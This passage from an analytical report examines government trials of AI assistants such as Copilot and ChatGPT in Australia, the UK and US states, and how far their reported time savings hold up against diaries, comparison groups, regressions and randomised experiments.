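The clearest test of staff's own forecasts comes from the Australian Treasury's part of the trial, in which 218 staff used M365 Copilot for 14 weeks, from 20 May to 23 August 2024. According to the Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), evaluators asked staff beforehand how much of their weekly workload "could be performed more effectively with the help of automation", and afterwards how much of it Copilot had helped them perform more effectively. The response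 rates were 66% before the trial and 59% after it, and the evaluators could match 100 people across the two surveys.

| Share of weekly workload | Expected before the trial | Reported after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 6% | 59% |
| 25–50% | 75% | 38% |
| 50–75% | 15% | 2% |
| 75–100% | 4% | 1% |

Before the trial, 94 of the 100 people expected Copilot to help with more than a quarter of their work. Afterwards, 41 said it had. Using the midpoint of the band each person chose, they expected help with 42% of their workload on average and reported getting help with 24%. The 24% figure is probably too high, because the lowest band includes people whom Copilot hardly helped.

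Treasury staff, judging their own jobs, expected 42%, which is very close to the Turing Institute's diary-based estimate that activities AI could support take up 41% of public-sector working time. However, Treasury staff don't represent all public servants, and the two figures measure slightly different things. After 14 weeks with a real tool, the staff's figure fell to 24%. None of these percentages is a share of time saved, and for some staff the benefit may have been better writing.

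The comparison is imperfect because the first question was about automation in general and the second was about Copilot. Before the trial, 79% of respondents had at least a little personal experience with generative AI, so some may have had a more capable chatbot in mind when they answered the first question. Participants later complained that Copilot did worse than ChatGPT, partly because the Treasury's security rules kept it from using the internet. Some of the drop may therefore come from comparing AI in general with one restricted product.

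Other questions mentioned Copilot both times, though, and responses to those also became less positive. Before the trial, 85% of the matched group agreed that Copilot would speed up their tasks, and 49% agreed afterwards that it had. Agreement that it would reduce time spent on low-value tasks was 92% before the trial, and 61% agreed afterwards that it had. The share who were negative about using Copilot at the Treasury rose from zero to about one in five.

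The surveys probably understate the disappointment. The evaluators suspected that people who found Copilot unhelpful stopped using it and ignored the later surveys. The trial's short length has the opposite effect. A Microsoft representative had told the department that learning to use the product well can take up to 12 weeks, which was nearly the whole trial.

Participants also used Copilot less than expected. By the end, 22% of respondents had used it at least four or five times a week, and 37% less than once a week. In short surveys during the trial, the share who had used it less than once a week or never rose from 24% to 40%, though few people answered the later surveys. Participants said that they had trouble finding the right prompts, that summaries attributed statements to the wrong people, and that Copilot could not handle tasks spanning several applications.

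Copilot helped some participants a great deal. One had to assess three suppliers' quotes against a set of criteria, which usually took six to seven hours. With Copilot it took less than an hour, including checking the results. Savings this large can still add little to the average if the task comes up only a few times a year.

The Treasury also surveyed 49 managers of people in the trial. Of these managers, 41% saw a positive effect on their staff's work processes and 59% saw none, while 63% of users reported a positive effect. Most managers also saw no change in the efficiency (59%), quality (65%) or timeliness (80%) of their team's work.

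In the whole-of-government trial, by contrast, about 65% of managers noticed better quality and efficiency in their teams. Those managers answered the survey for Copilot users, so they had the tool themselves, and the Treasury's group was small. Managers may also miss small savings that staff spend on other work. But the gap between the Treasury's users and their managers suggests that any time Copilot saved seldom made work arrive noticeably sooner.

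The evaluators did not measure minutes saved, although they worked out how few minutes a week would cover the cost of a licence.

### ChatGPT pilots in two American states

Participants in Pennsylvania's pilot reported the largest saving in any of these trials. *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025) covers the pilot, which ran from March 2024 to March 2025. The state gave ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, to 175 employees in 14 agencies, and 136 of them gave feedback. Participants answered short surveys every other week for about eight weeks, then an exit survey in which they estimated that they spent an average of 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95 minutes a day.

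The 95 minutes that Pennsylvania's users reported saving is 21% of a 444-minute day, which makes this the only one of these trials where the reported saving reached the fifth that the Tony Blair Institute forecast. If the 35 minutes covers all the time the tasks took, the same work would have taken 130 minutes without ChatGPT, a cut of 73%. The true cut was probably smaller, because participants said they had to adjust ChatGPT's output throughout the pilot, and some may not have counted that editing as time spent using it.

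The participants were volunteers, and the state hand-picked the first group from among them. They tended to be between 35 and 54 and to have a postgraduate degree, though nearly half had never used ChatGPT before. The state warned that they did not represent its workforce. In the exit survey, 30% were "superusers", who used the tool consistently for many tasks, while 48% used it occasionally and for no specific task. Such occasional users seem unlikely to save an hour and a half every day. In so small a group, a few very large answers can raise the average.

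Pennsylvania's staff also overestimated how many tasks they would use ChatGPT for. At the start they predicted an average of six, but in the fortnightly surveys they reported about half as many. Some didn't trust its answers. One participant who searched for legal cases found that the ones ChatGPT gave did not exist or did not contain the law it described. Others meant to use it but forgot, or could not find time to learn. OpenAI also released features such as Deep Research too late for the pilot to cover them.

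The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated the 95-minute figure in an August 2026 article on the state's rules for employees' use of AI, though the pilot's users had worked with models from 2024 and early 2025. The article also reported that Massachusetts had announced in February that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch.

North Carolina modelled its own pilot on Pennsylvania's. From March to June 2025, 36 employees in the state treasurer's office used ChatGPT Enterprise. According to the NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), users first reported saving 15 to 30 minutes a day. By the end, they reported saving 30 to more than 60 minutes, which is about 7% to 14% or more of a 444-minute day. Reviewing an audit-related request, for example, took 90 minutes by hand and 30 to 40 with ChatGPT.

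The department attributed the increase to growing skill, which is plausible and agrees with what Microsoft told the Australian Treasury about learning time. But the 36 participants submitted only 38 survey forms, so most people cannot have answered both early and late. The higher figure may come partly from a different set of people.

### The NHS figure of 43 minutes

England's health service ran the biggest of these trials, with more than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations, but its headline estimate of time saved has the weakest basis. The UK government's October 2025 press release announcing the results quoted the head of Microsoft's British business, who said the AI assistant gave healthcare workers back "a reported 43 minutes every day". NHS England used the same figure to justify its 2026 rollout, saying the assistant could free up two days a month for each person, which equals 43 minutes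 on each of 21 working days.

Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”* reports that, according to documents released under freedom of information law, the figure came from 86 case studies by people who had chosen to take part. A large survey of the 30,000 users would have given it some weight. Nobody had measured the time, and a company that sells Copilot rollouts wrote the report. The same document contained much smaller numbers, and the article's headline gives 12 minutes a day as the real one. Office Watch puts the value of the NHS deal at about £120 million.

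The 86 people who wrote case studies are about 0.3% of those with access. People tend to write up case studies when a tool has worked well for them, so their average is closer to what successful users gain than to what a typical nurse or administrator gains. The 43-minute average may be accurate for those 86 people, but a forecast for the whole service multiplies it by half a million staff, which assumes that everyone else will save as much. A saving of 43 minutes is nearly 10% of a 444-minute day, while a saving of 12 minutes would be 2.7%.

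### Each result as a share of the working day

The most recent of these results comes from Japan, where users of the Gennai platform reported saving 22 minutes a day, slightly less than the British figure for M365 Copilot. The Japanese survey was held about a year or more after users in the other trials gave their answers. The countries, tools and questions differ too much to show whether newer models save more time, but the Gennai result does not suggest a large increase.

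The two surveys with more than 6,000 answers found the smallest savings, 22 and 26 minutes. Every trial that reported minutes and had fewer than 500 answers found a larger saving. Small pilots often attract keener staff and give each person more help, either of which could explain the pattern. The trial of coding assistants also involved a different kind of work.

The table again uses the British 444-minute day for every country.

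| Trial | Answers | Reported saving a day | Share of the day | Whose average it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gennai, Japan, August–September 2026 | 6,439 | 22 minutes | 5% | Officials in the agency's survey |
| M365 Copilot, UK government, September–December 2024 | 7,115, or 36% of licences | 26 minutes | 6% | Licence holders who answered, nearly all of them users |
| M365 Copilot, NHS, results announced October 2025 | 86 case studies, from more than 30,000 staff | 43 minutes | 10% | People who chose to contribute a case study |
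| ChatGPT, North Carolina treasurer, March–June 2025 | 36 people | 30 to 60 minutes or more | 7% to 14% or more | Volunteers, at the end of the pilot |
| Coding assistants, UK government, November 2024–February 2025 | 424, or 33% of activated licences | 56 minutes | 13% | Programmers and other technical staff who answered |
| M365 Copilot, Australian government, January–June 2024 | 831, or 14% of licences | About 60 minutes, only on days with a suitable task | Up to 14% | Users who answered, for summarising, drafting or searching |
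| ChatGPT, Pennsylvania, March 2024–March 2025 | 136 people, or 78% of participants, gave feedback | 95 minutes | 21% | Volunteers who answered the exit survey |
| M365 Copilot, Australian Treasury, May–August 2024 | 136, a 59% response rate | Not measured | Not measured | No average in minutes; 59% of the matched group had help with a quarter of their work or less |

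## Trials that checked users' answers

Most evaluations of government AI trials report users' estimates of the time they saved without checking them. Two British ministries in the cross-government trial of M365 Copilot tried to check the estimates in their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade asked staff for an estimate each time they used the assistant, subtracted wasted effort, and later timed a few people at work. The Department for Work and Pensions compared licence holders with colleagues who had no licence.

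The evaluations came out in August 2025 and January 2026, but both cover Copilot as it was in late 2024 and early 2025. Business department staff who kept diaries reported savings that work out at about 56 minutes a day, or about 24 minutes after subtracting wasted effort. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced a saving of 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks.

### How the diaries handled wasted effort

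The business department asked its licence holders to fill in the November 2024 diary whether or not they used Copilot. It received 312 diaries, and 300 people agreed to let it analyse theirs. For each use, diarists recorded how long the task took with Copilot, how long they guessed it would have taken without it, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence.

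An official's raw saving was the time she thought a task would have taken without Copilot, minus the time she spent on it with Copilot. The department counted this saving only if she used the output and would have done the task anyway. Otherwise, it counted the time she spent as a loss. For example, if an official spends 20 minutes making a chart with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand, her raw saving is 100 minutes. If she would never have made the chart without Copilot, the department records a loss of 20 minutes instead.

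Diarists logged 1,424 uses, and the analysts left out 13 of them when they calculated time savings. Some diarists had lumped several tasks together, and others had typed minutes into a box meant for hours. The remaining uses gave these averages:

| Task | Uses | Hours saved per use, as reported | After subtracting unused outputs | After subtracting novel tasks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
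| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails and messages | 152 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Asking simple questions | 124 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Other | 83 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Searching for information | 56 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
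| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Reviewing code | 17 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The estimated time saving for drafting falls only slightly after adjustment, probably because officials have to write their briefings with or without Copilot. For data analysis, it falls from 2.0 hours to 0.6, mostly because people would not otherwise have done some of the analyses. The longer someone thinks a task would take by hand, the larger the raw saving, and the more it falls if they say they would not have done the task without Copilot. After these adjustments, Copilot adds time to image and scheduling tasks.

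The subtraction counts only time, not the value of the work. An analysis that an official attempted only because she had Copilot counts as a loss even if it improved a decision. The question's wording may also have lowered the figures. It asked whether the diarist would have done the task *that week*, so someone who would have done it a month later could answer no, and the department would then have recorded a real saving as a loss.

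Checking time could have the opposite effect. The diary asked how long the task took and did not mention checking, so some people may have left it out. Checking took longer with Copilot in 30% of the logged uses for slides and 29% of those for code review, but it was quicker in 51% of those for emails.

The savings were also uneven, which the averages don't show. When the department plotted the raw figures, the middle of the distribution was around zero hours for every task, and most of the extreme values were large savings. "Around zero" could still mean several minutes, since the scale was in hours. But a minority of uses must have produced much of the average, and overestimates of the time saved in those uses would distort it most.

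### Minutes per diarist per day

The department published savings per use but not the daily total. Multiplying each saving in the table by the number of uses, adding up the results, and dividing by 300 diarists and five working days gives a rough daily figure per diarist.

| Calculation from the published table | Hours saved by all diarists in the week | Minutes per diarist per day | Share of a 444-minute day |
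|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1,392 | 56 | 13% |
| After subtracting unused outputs | 1,163 | 47 | 10% |
| After subtracting novel tasks too | 603 | 24 | 5% |

Novel tasks account for about 70% of the fall in the saving. Drafting documents and summarising meetings make up a quarter of the uses but just over half of the remaining saving.

The 24 minutes could be out by up to three minutes either way, because the department rounded each average to a tenth of an hour. The table also leaves out 88 uses for checking one's own writing. A chart in the same evaluation shows a saving of 0.1 hours for each of these, and 0.7 hours for brainstorming, where the table has 0.5. Using the chart's figures would raise the 24 minutes to about 25. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) lists brainstorming among the tasks that took less time with Copilot, which may be based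 on the chart's figure.

The result is very close to the 26 minutes a day that users reported in the cross-government survey, but the agreement proves little because the two studies measured time differently. The Government Digital Service asked users for one estimate covering the whole day and capped each person's saving at an hour. The business department added up savings on single tasks, and it warned that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments. Its diaries also support an estimate of either 56 minutes or 24, depending on how the analyst treats wasted and novel work.

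Diarists were also keener than licence holders in general. About 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the people the department picked at random. The department did not reweight the results because it found that the two groups were equally satisfied with Copilot, but they may still have saved different amounts of time.

Microsoft's dashboard showed that 67% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in the main diary week. If all these users saved as much time as the diarists, and other licence holders saved none, the average saving would be about 16 minutes per licence. If only the diarists saved time, it would be about 7 minutes.

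### Checking the diaries against usage logs

The dashboard also recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over the 63 working days of the pilot, or 1.14 a day. The diarists logged an average of 0.95 uses a day.

These numbers look consistent, but one use can take several actions. The diary included a question about how many prompts each task needed. If a typical use took two actions, the dashboard figure would mean about 0.6 uses a day for the average user, well below what the diarists logged. Such a gap could mean that keener staff kept the diaries.

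At the logged rate of 1.14 actions a day, a user would have to save about 21 minutes with each action to save 24 minutes a day. That is believable for writing up a long meeting but hard to believe for an email. The unadjusted diary total of 56 minutes a day would require 49 minutes per action, so it is very unlikely to hold for the average licence holder.

Use was also concentrated in Word, Teams and Outlook. On a typical day, about 10% to 15% of licence holders used Copilot in each of them. In Excel and PowerPoint the figure never rose above 7%, so even a large time saving per spreadsheet would have added little to the department's total.

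The department could not go on to compare what each diarist wrote down with what she did, because the dashboard did not provide data on individuals. The daily average also does not account for leave, sickness or part-time hours, so the real rate on a day at work is somewhat higher.

### Eleven people under observation

The department watched people work to check whether the diaries were biased. Between 24 February and 5 March 2025, two researchers ran 11 sessions in which participants did fictional tasks. Six participants had Copilot and five worked without it. Those five were colleagues in similar jobs and grades whom diarists had named.

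Five people wrote a summary comparing two reports and then a short email to senior staff about it. The other six analysed a made-up dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. Everyone shared their screen and thought aloud. The researchers timed the tasks from the recordings, and a colleague who did not know who had used Copilot scored each output from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with and without | Quality with and without |
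|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 |

Copilot cut the time spent on the summaries by 70% and improved their quality. In Excel, people with Copilot took 22% longer and did worse work. They made slides faster, but the slides were far less accurate, perhaps partly because the analysis they were presenting was poorer.

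Each time is an average of three people, except the times without Copilot for the summary and the email, which are averages of two, so one slow reader could account for much of the 41 minutes. The department acknowledged that differences in skill might explain some of the results and said that the results should only supplement the diaries. Its conclusion still used them to argue that bias had only a small effect on the reported savings.

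The sessions and the diaries gave different results for data analysis and slides. Diarists thought Copilot saved them 0.6 hours on each data analysis, even after the subtractions, but in the sessions it made the work slower. For slides, the diaries showed no saving, while the sessions showed a saving of nearly eight minutes but much less accurate work. Both methods showed that Copilot saved a lot of time on summaries.

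For emails, the department considered the observed saving similar to the diary figure because both were small. But the diary average was 0.2 hours per email, which could be anything from 9 to 15 minutes before rounding, while the observed saving was 13 seconds. People without Copilot wrote the whole test email in less than eight minutes. Real emails may take longer, but an average saving of at least nine minutes still seems unlikely. Email was the second most common use in the diaries.

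The most common use, turning meetings into notes, did not fit into a one-hour session, so the department never tested it this way.

### Comparing users with colleagues at DWP

DWP gave out 3,549 Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025. They went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served and often at a manager's discretion. All of them worked in central offices rather than Jobcentres, the ministry's local offices, so the results don't cover most face-to-face work with the public. In February 2025 the evaluators surveyed every licence holder and received 1,716 responses (48%). They excluded three from people who said they did not have Copilot on their work laptops. In March they invited 9,300 colleagues without licences to respond, and 2,535 (27%) did.

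Both groups were asked about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails, searching for information and scheduling meetings. The evaluators describe the answers as time saved in one place and time spent in another. Only time spent makes sense for people who did not have the tool, so a "saving" here means how much less time licence holders reported spending than comparable colleagues did. This measure has the advantage of automatically counting novel tasks against the assistant, since extra work appears as extra time.

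People answered in time bands, and the evaluators converted each band to its lowest value, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. This makes the differences crude. If the next band started at 30, someone who spent 29 minutes on email and someone who spent 31 would appear to differ by 15 minutes.

The evaluators then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome differs between groups once other measured differences are held constant. In simplified form the model is:

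Tᵢ = a + b × Cᵢ + c × Xᵢ + eᵢ

Tᵢ is the average time that person i spends on the eight tasks, and Cᵢ is 1 if that person has a licence and 0 if not. Xᵢ is the person's other characteristics, such as grade and age, and eᵢ is the part of Tᵢ that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient b is the difference in time between licence holders and non-holders with the same characteristics X. It is negative if licence holders spend less time, and the evaluation presents the size of that difference as the time saved.

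They estimated this equation together with two others, for job satisfaction and for satisfaction with the quality of one's own work, using seemingly unrelated regression. This method allows for people with an unexplained high score on one outcome also having one on another. It can make estimates more precise, but when all the equations contain the same characteristics, it gives the same estimates as running them separately. It does not correct for self-selection.

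The evaluators settled their analysis plan before collecting any data. They also set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were running eleven main tests, and with that many, one can easily look significant by chance. These precautions make it unlikely that they chose the model because it gave a good result.

### Why the estimate jumped from 11 to 19 minutes

The plan included nine versions of the model, each adding another characteristic. The estimate hardly moved until the evaluators added interest in AI.

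| Characteristics held constant | Estimated saving, minutes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area and grade | 11 | 8 to 13 |
| The same, plus gender, age and type of job | 12 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus health conditions | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

The evaluators' explanation is that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks to begin with, perhaps because they like to experiment or polish their emails. Suppose that keen staff spend 20 minutes longer than other staff, and that 80% of licence holders are keen but only 40% of the comparison group are. Without Copilot, licence holders would then spend eight minutes longer on average than the comparison group. If Copilot saved them 19 minutes, they would appear to save only 11. These figures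 are invented, but they reproduce the jump.

This may well be right, because the two groups differed far more in their attitudes to AI than in anything else. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (very strong), the association between having a licence and initial interest in Copilot was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for grade and 0.16 for job role. An analysis that ignored interest would therefore be comparing enthusiasts with everyone else.

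In February 2025, the fifth month of the trial, the survey asked users how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot at the ministry. Someone whom Copilot had helped might well remember being keener than she was. The model would then be adjusting partly for an effect of using Copilot, which can push an estimate up or down. Adjusting for experience with AI tools has the same weakness, because the evaluators describe it as *current* experience in their list of model versions, and using Copilot adds to it.

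About eight of the 19 minutes therefore depend on how accurately people remembered their enthusiasm before the trial. A survey at that time would have settled this, but DWP did not run one.

Adjusting for interest reduced the estimated gain in job satisfaction from 0.67 to 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, and to 0.56 with experience included, but left the gain in perceived work quality at about 0.49. Keen staff seem to have been more satisfied with their jobs anyway, which had exaggerated Copilot's apparent effect on satisfaction. The evaluators warned that self-selection might exaggerate the benefits in general, but their model implies that it understated the time saved.

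### What 19 minutes can mean

Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that DWP staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day, and the ministry's summary uses almost the same words. If that were the total saved per day, it would be 4% of a 444-minute day, a little below the cross-government figure. But the outcome in the model is an average over eight tasks, so the result implies a fall of about 155 minutes in the total daily time spent on them.

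A total of 155 minutes a day is not credible given the users' own answers. When the survey asked how much time Copilot saved them per day on the tasks they used it for, about 30% said more than an hour, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, 27% said less than 30 minutes and about 10% reported no saving. Even if everyone in the two middle groups had saved the full 60 or 30 minutes, an average of 155 minutes would require the people in the top group to save about seven hours each, out of a working day of 7 hours and 24 minutes.

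The average saving is about 37 minutes a day if each band is counted at its middle and the top band at 60 minutes, as the Government Digital Service did. This average is calculated from the published percentages and, like every figure from trials without a comparison group, rests on users' guesses about their own savings. DWP did not check this plausible daily total against its comparison group, and nobody can convert the figure it did check into a plausible daily total.

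The task estimates could be too large because searching for information, summarising it and editing the result overlap, so a person could report the same half hour under more than one heading. Banded answers may also overstate tasks that people do only occasionally.

Licence holders may also differ from their colleagues in ways the model missed. Comparing DWP's task estimates with the business department's diaries gives some reason to suspect this. Only the pattern is comparable, because the diaries measured savings per use and DWP measured time per day.

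| Task | Business department: minutes saved per use, after subtractions | DWP: minutes less per day than the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or information | 48 | 24 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 42 | 9 |
| Searching for information | 42 | 26 |
| Data analysis (at DWP, also coding) | 36 | 15 |
| Writing an email | 12 | 25 |
| Checking one's own writing | 6 | 17 |
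| Scheduling | −36 | 19 |

Scheduling stands out because the two departments' results conflict. The business department's staff lost time on it and were dissatisfied with 36% of the uses they logged. At DWP, licence holders spent 19 minutes a day less on it than their colleagues, the same as the average gap across all eight tasks. The business department's diaries contain only 14 uses for scheduling, so the conflict may be due to chance. But if Copilot was little help with scheduling, the 19-minute gap must come from differences between licence holders and their colleagues, and the same differences could be inflating the other seven estimates.

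Meetings showed the smallest gap, which is puzzling because DWP's interviewees named meeting notes among their most common uses of Copilot. Perhaps people with Copilot began producing notes of meetings that nobody had minuted before, which would add time.

In the comparison, licence holders reported spending less time than their colleagues on all eight tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. The total difference over a whole day is unknown.

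### The limits the evaluators gave

DWP's evaluators called the comparison group an improvement on earlier government studies, but acknowledged that because they had not allocated licences at random, they could not rule out the influence of unmeasured factors such as motivation or team culture. They thought people with good experiences might have been more likely to answer. Users unsure which time band to choose may have picked a favourable one, and some may have wanted to keep their licences. In the survey, 77% said they were extremely interested in an extension.

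They also described the regression estimates as generally more conservative than users' direct answers. This is only partly reassuring, because the regression also uses self-reported times. With a comparison group, people don't have to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, but both groups still have to remember how long they spent on email.

The business department listed some of the same limitations. It had no survey from before the pilot, and it used its comparison group only for the observed tasks and for interviews with six colleagues who had no licence. Its interviewees gave a possible reason why averages from one department don't apply well to others. People in human resources, communications and commercial roles found Copilot a good fit, while lawyers and policy officials, who need exact wording and a lot of context, found it less useful.

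### Before-and-after studies from 2026

Some newer studies compare the same staff or offices at two points in time. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed a 2025 pilot of M365 Copilot at North Carolina's transport department, where about 175 employees had the assistant for eight weeks. They completed a survey before they got access, which provided a baseline that both British ministries lacked. The department told them to avoid confidential information and encouraged low-risk tasks such as drafting internal messages, so the pilot covered only part of their work.

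*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) used processing times instead of opinions. Two government internal control offices in Brazil trained their staff in a structured method for working with free versions of commercial AI tools. Average processing time per case fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days (18%) in one office and from 34 to 17 days (50%) in the other.

A case spends much of its processing time waiting, so an office can finish it in fewer days without saving hours of work, for example by changing the order in which it handles cases. In the first office, the time for some types of case fell by around 90% or more, which is more than faster writing is likely to explain. A new method and a training course came in at the same time as the AI, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The first office also issued 214 advisory notices, up from 28, so its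 staff were doing more as well as finishing sooner.

By February 2026, the Department for Business and Trade's in-house assistant had replaced the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs, such as checking the papers that officials send to ministers, according to the department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026). Savings in its Copilot diaries ranged from 1.3 hours for drafting a document to a loss of time on scheduling, so the average across everything people tried with a general assistant is a poor guide to what a tool built for one of those jobs would save.

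Comparison groups that don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. DWP surveyed its comparison group in March 2025, a month before it gave every employee the free version of Copilot. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries published in November, found that 55% of British public-sector workers in its sample had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in 2023. In the EU countries it covered, 65% had used it, although only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. A similar trial today would have to ask people without licences which AI tools they use, and it would measure what a paid assistant adds to those tools.

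## Randomised experiments and workplace records

The Department for Work and Pensions had to adjust its estimate of Copilot's effect for differences in people's interest in AI. A department that hands out licences by lottery doesn't need this adjustment. Suppose 200 officials ask for Copilot and the department draws 100 names. Keen staff and people with heavy inboxes will be spread fairly evenly between those who get a licence and those who don't, so any gap between the two groups comes from Copilot or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

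Assigning Copilot by lottery doesn't correct a poor measure of time. Officials who have it may still overstate how much it helped them, and in a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, software developers' own estimates were badly wrong. Automatic records don't rely on memory. Usage logs are the timestamps software keeps when someone opens an email, joins a call or edits a file. Payroll records show the hours and pay that an employer reports for each person.

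Few studies combine random assignment, automatic records and a government workforce. A trial at Ireland's central bank was randomised but relied on people to time themselves. A much larger experiment in private companies had both random assignment and automatic records. A Danish study used payroll records for the whole country, including teachers, but compared people who had chosen to use AI with people who had not. All three studies cover tools from 2023 and 2024.

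### A lottery at Ireland's central bank

Few public bodies had run a randomised trial of an AI assistant by early 2025. Britain's cross-government trial had no comparison group, and the Digital Transformation Agency describes Australia's as non-randomised. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce. The trial's 2024 entry in a public registry, under the same title, gives planned dates of 24 April to 10 July 2024.

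Staff chose to answer questions using either an insurance company's report on its finances and management or a large insurance dataset. Everyone first took a shorter test without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned some staff to use a web application built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and set up for the exercise they had chosen. The others worked from a PDF of the report or an Excel file with the data. The graders did not know who had used AI.

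| Exercise | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a report | Time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Questions about a report | Quality, out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Questions about a dataset | Time | 33.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Questions about a dataset | Quality, out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |

AI cut the time spent on the report by 34% and raised its quality score by 17%. It made no significant difference to the time spent on the dataset, and the answers were 12% worse.

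The business department's 11 observed sessions had shown the same split between reading and data tasks. The Irish trial had far more participants and assigned the tool at random, so the split is probably real, at least for tools of that generation.

Language models are supposed to be good at answering questions about a long report, but a 34% cut in time falls short of the 50% usually required in forecasts to count a task as exposed to AI. It would meet the 25% threshold that Henseke and colleagues used. An official who did one such task every day would save 17 minutes, or about 4% of a 444-minute day.

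The report result has several weaknesses:

- Participants timed themselves, at a moment of their choosing, and nobody could enforce the 60-minute limit. Some of those with AI spent time testing the tool or checking its answers, so a practised user might be faster.
- Two questions could be read as asking for a yes or no. Between 25% and 35% of the answers from people without AI were little more than that, and scored 0 or 1 out of 4. Under 5% of the answers from people with AI were so short. Part of the gain in quality therefore reflects longer answers to badly worded questions.
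- Adjusting for people's backgrounds and first-test scores reduced the quality gain from 0.32 points to 0.23, or about 12%. Two other statistical methods gave 0.30 and 0.34.
- About a quarter of the participants dropped out. The first test had 175 finishers, so some people left around or after the draw, which can unbalance the groups.

Because staff picked their own exercise, the dataset exercise attracted data specialists. Those without AI scored 91%, which left little room for AI to improve the result. Less skilled people might have gained more, although the 18 who had made mistakes in the first test did worse with AI in the second.

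People who scored in the bottom half on the first test seemed to gain most from AI on the report. Their average score rose from 1.38 to 2.12, though some of this would have happened anyway, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. The top half showed the reverse, falling from 2.72 to 2.05 without AI and from 2.67 to 2.28 with it, so AI appears to have been worth roughly a quarter of a point to them.

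The AI group also did well on questions that could be answered from one section of the report, but poorly when they had to gather information from throughout it. Policy teams in the British trial complained of the same problem with Copilot. Much government work depends on scattered information. A policy official's briefing, for example, usually draws on several documents, some of which contradict each other.

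Another design has each person work both with and without AI, so that differences in people's writing speed cancel out and researchers can learn more from a small sample. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, a registered Australian experiment due to start in August 2024, gives each public servant four fictional policy tasks of up to 30 minutes, two with AI and two without, assigned at random. Independent public servants grade the results.

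Short exercises of this kind measure what AI can do with a suitable task when participants are given the tool. They do not measure how often such tasks come up or whether officials would think to use AI for them. To measure those, researchers have to follow people through their ordinary work.

### Copilot in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers in 66 large companies, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received M365 Copilot for six months. The researchers compared the two groups using logs from Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, including logs from before the experiment.

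In the November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues' main finding was that the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the experiment. That is 24 minutes a day, or 5% of a 37-hour week. These users also worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks.

The May 2025 version gives the most detail. It reports each effect both as an average over everyone who received a licence and as an estimate for regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

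| Measure | Before Copilot | Change per licence | Change for regular users | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 | Yes |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Email conversations answered a week | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | No |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | No |
| Time in Word, hours a week | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | No |
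| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 | No |
| Days to complete a shared document | 12 | −1.7 | −3.0 | Yes |

The average per licence keeps the full benefit of the lottery, because it compares everyone who won with everyone who lost, whether or not they used the tool. The figure for regular users takes an extra step:

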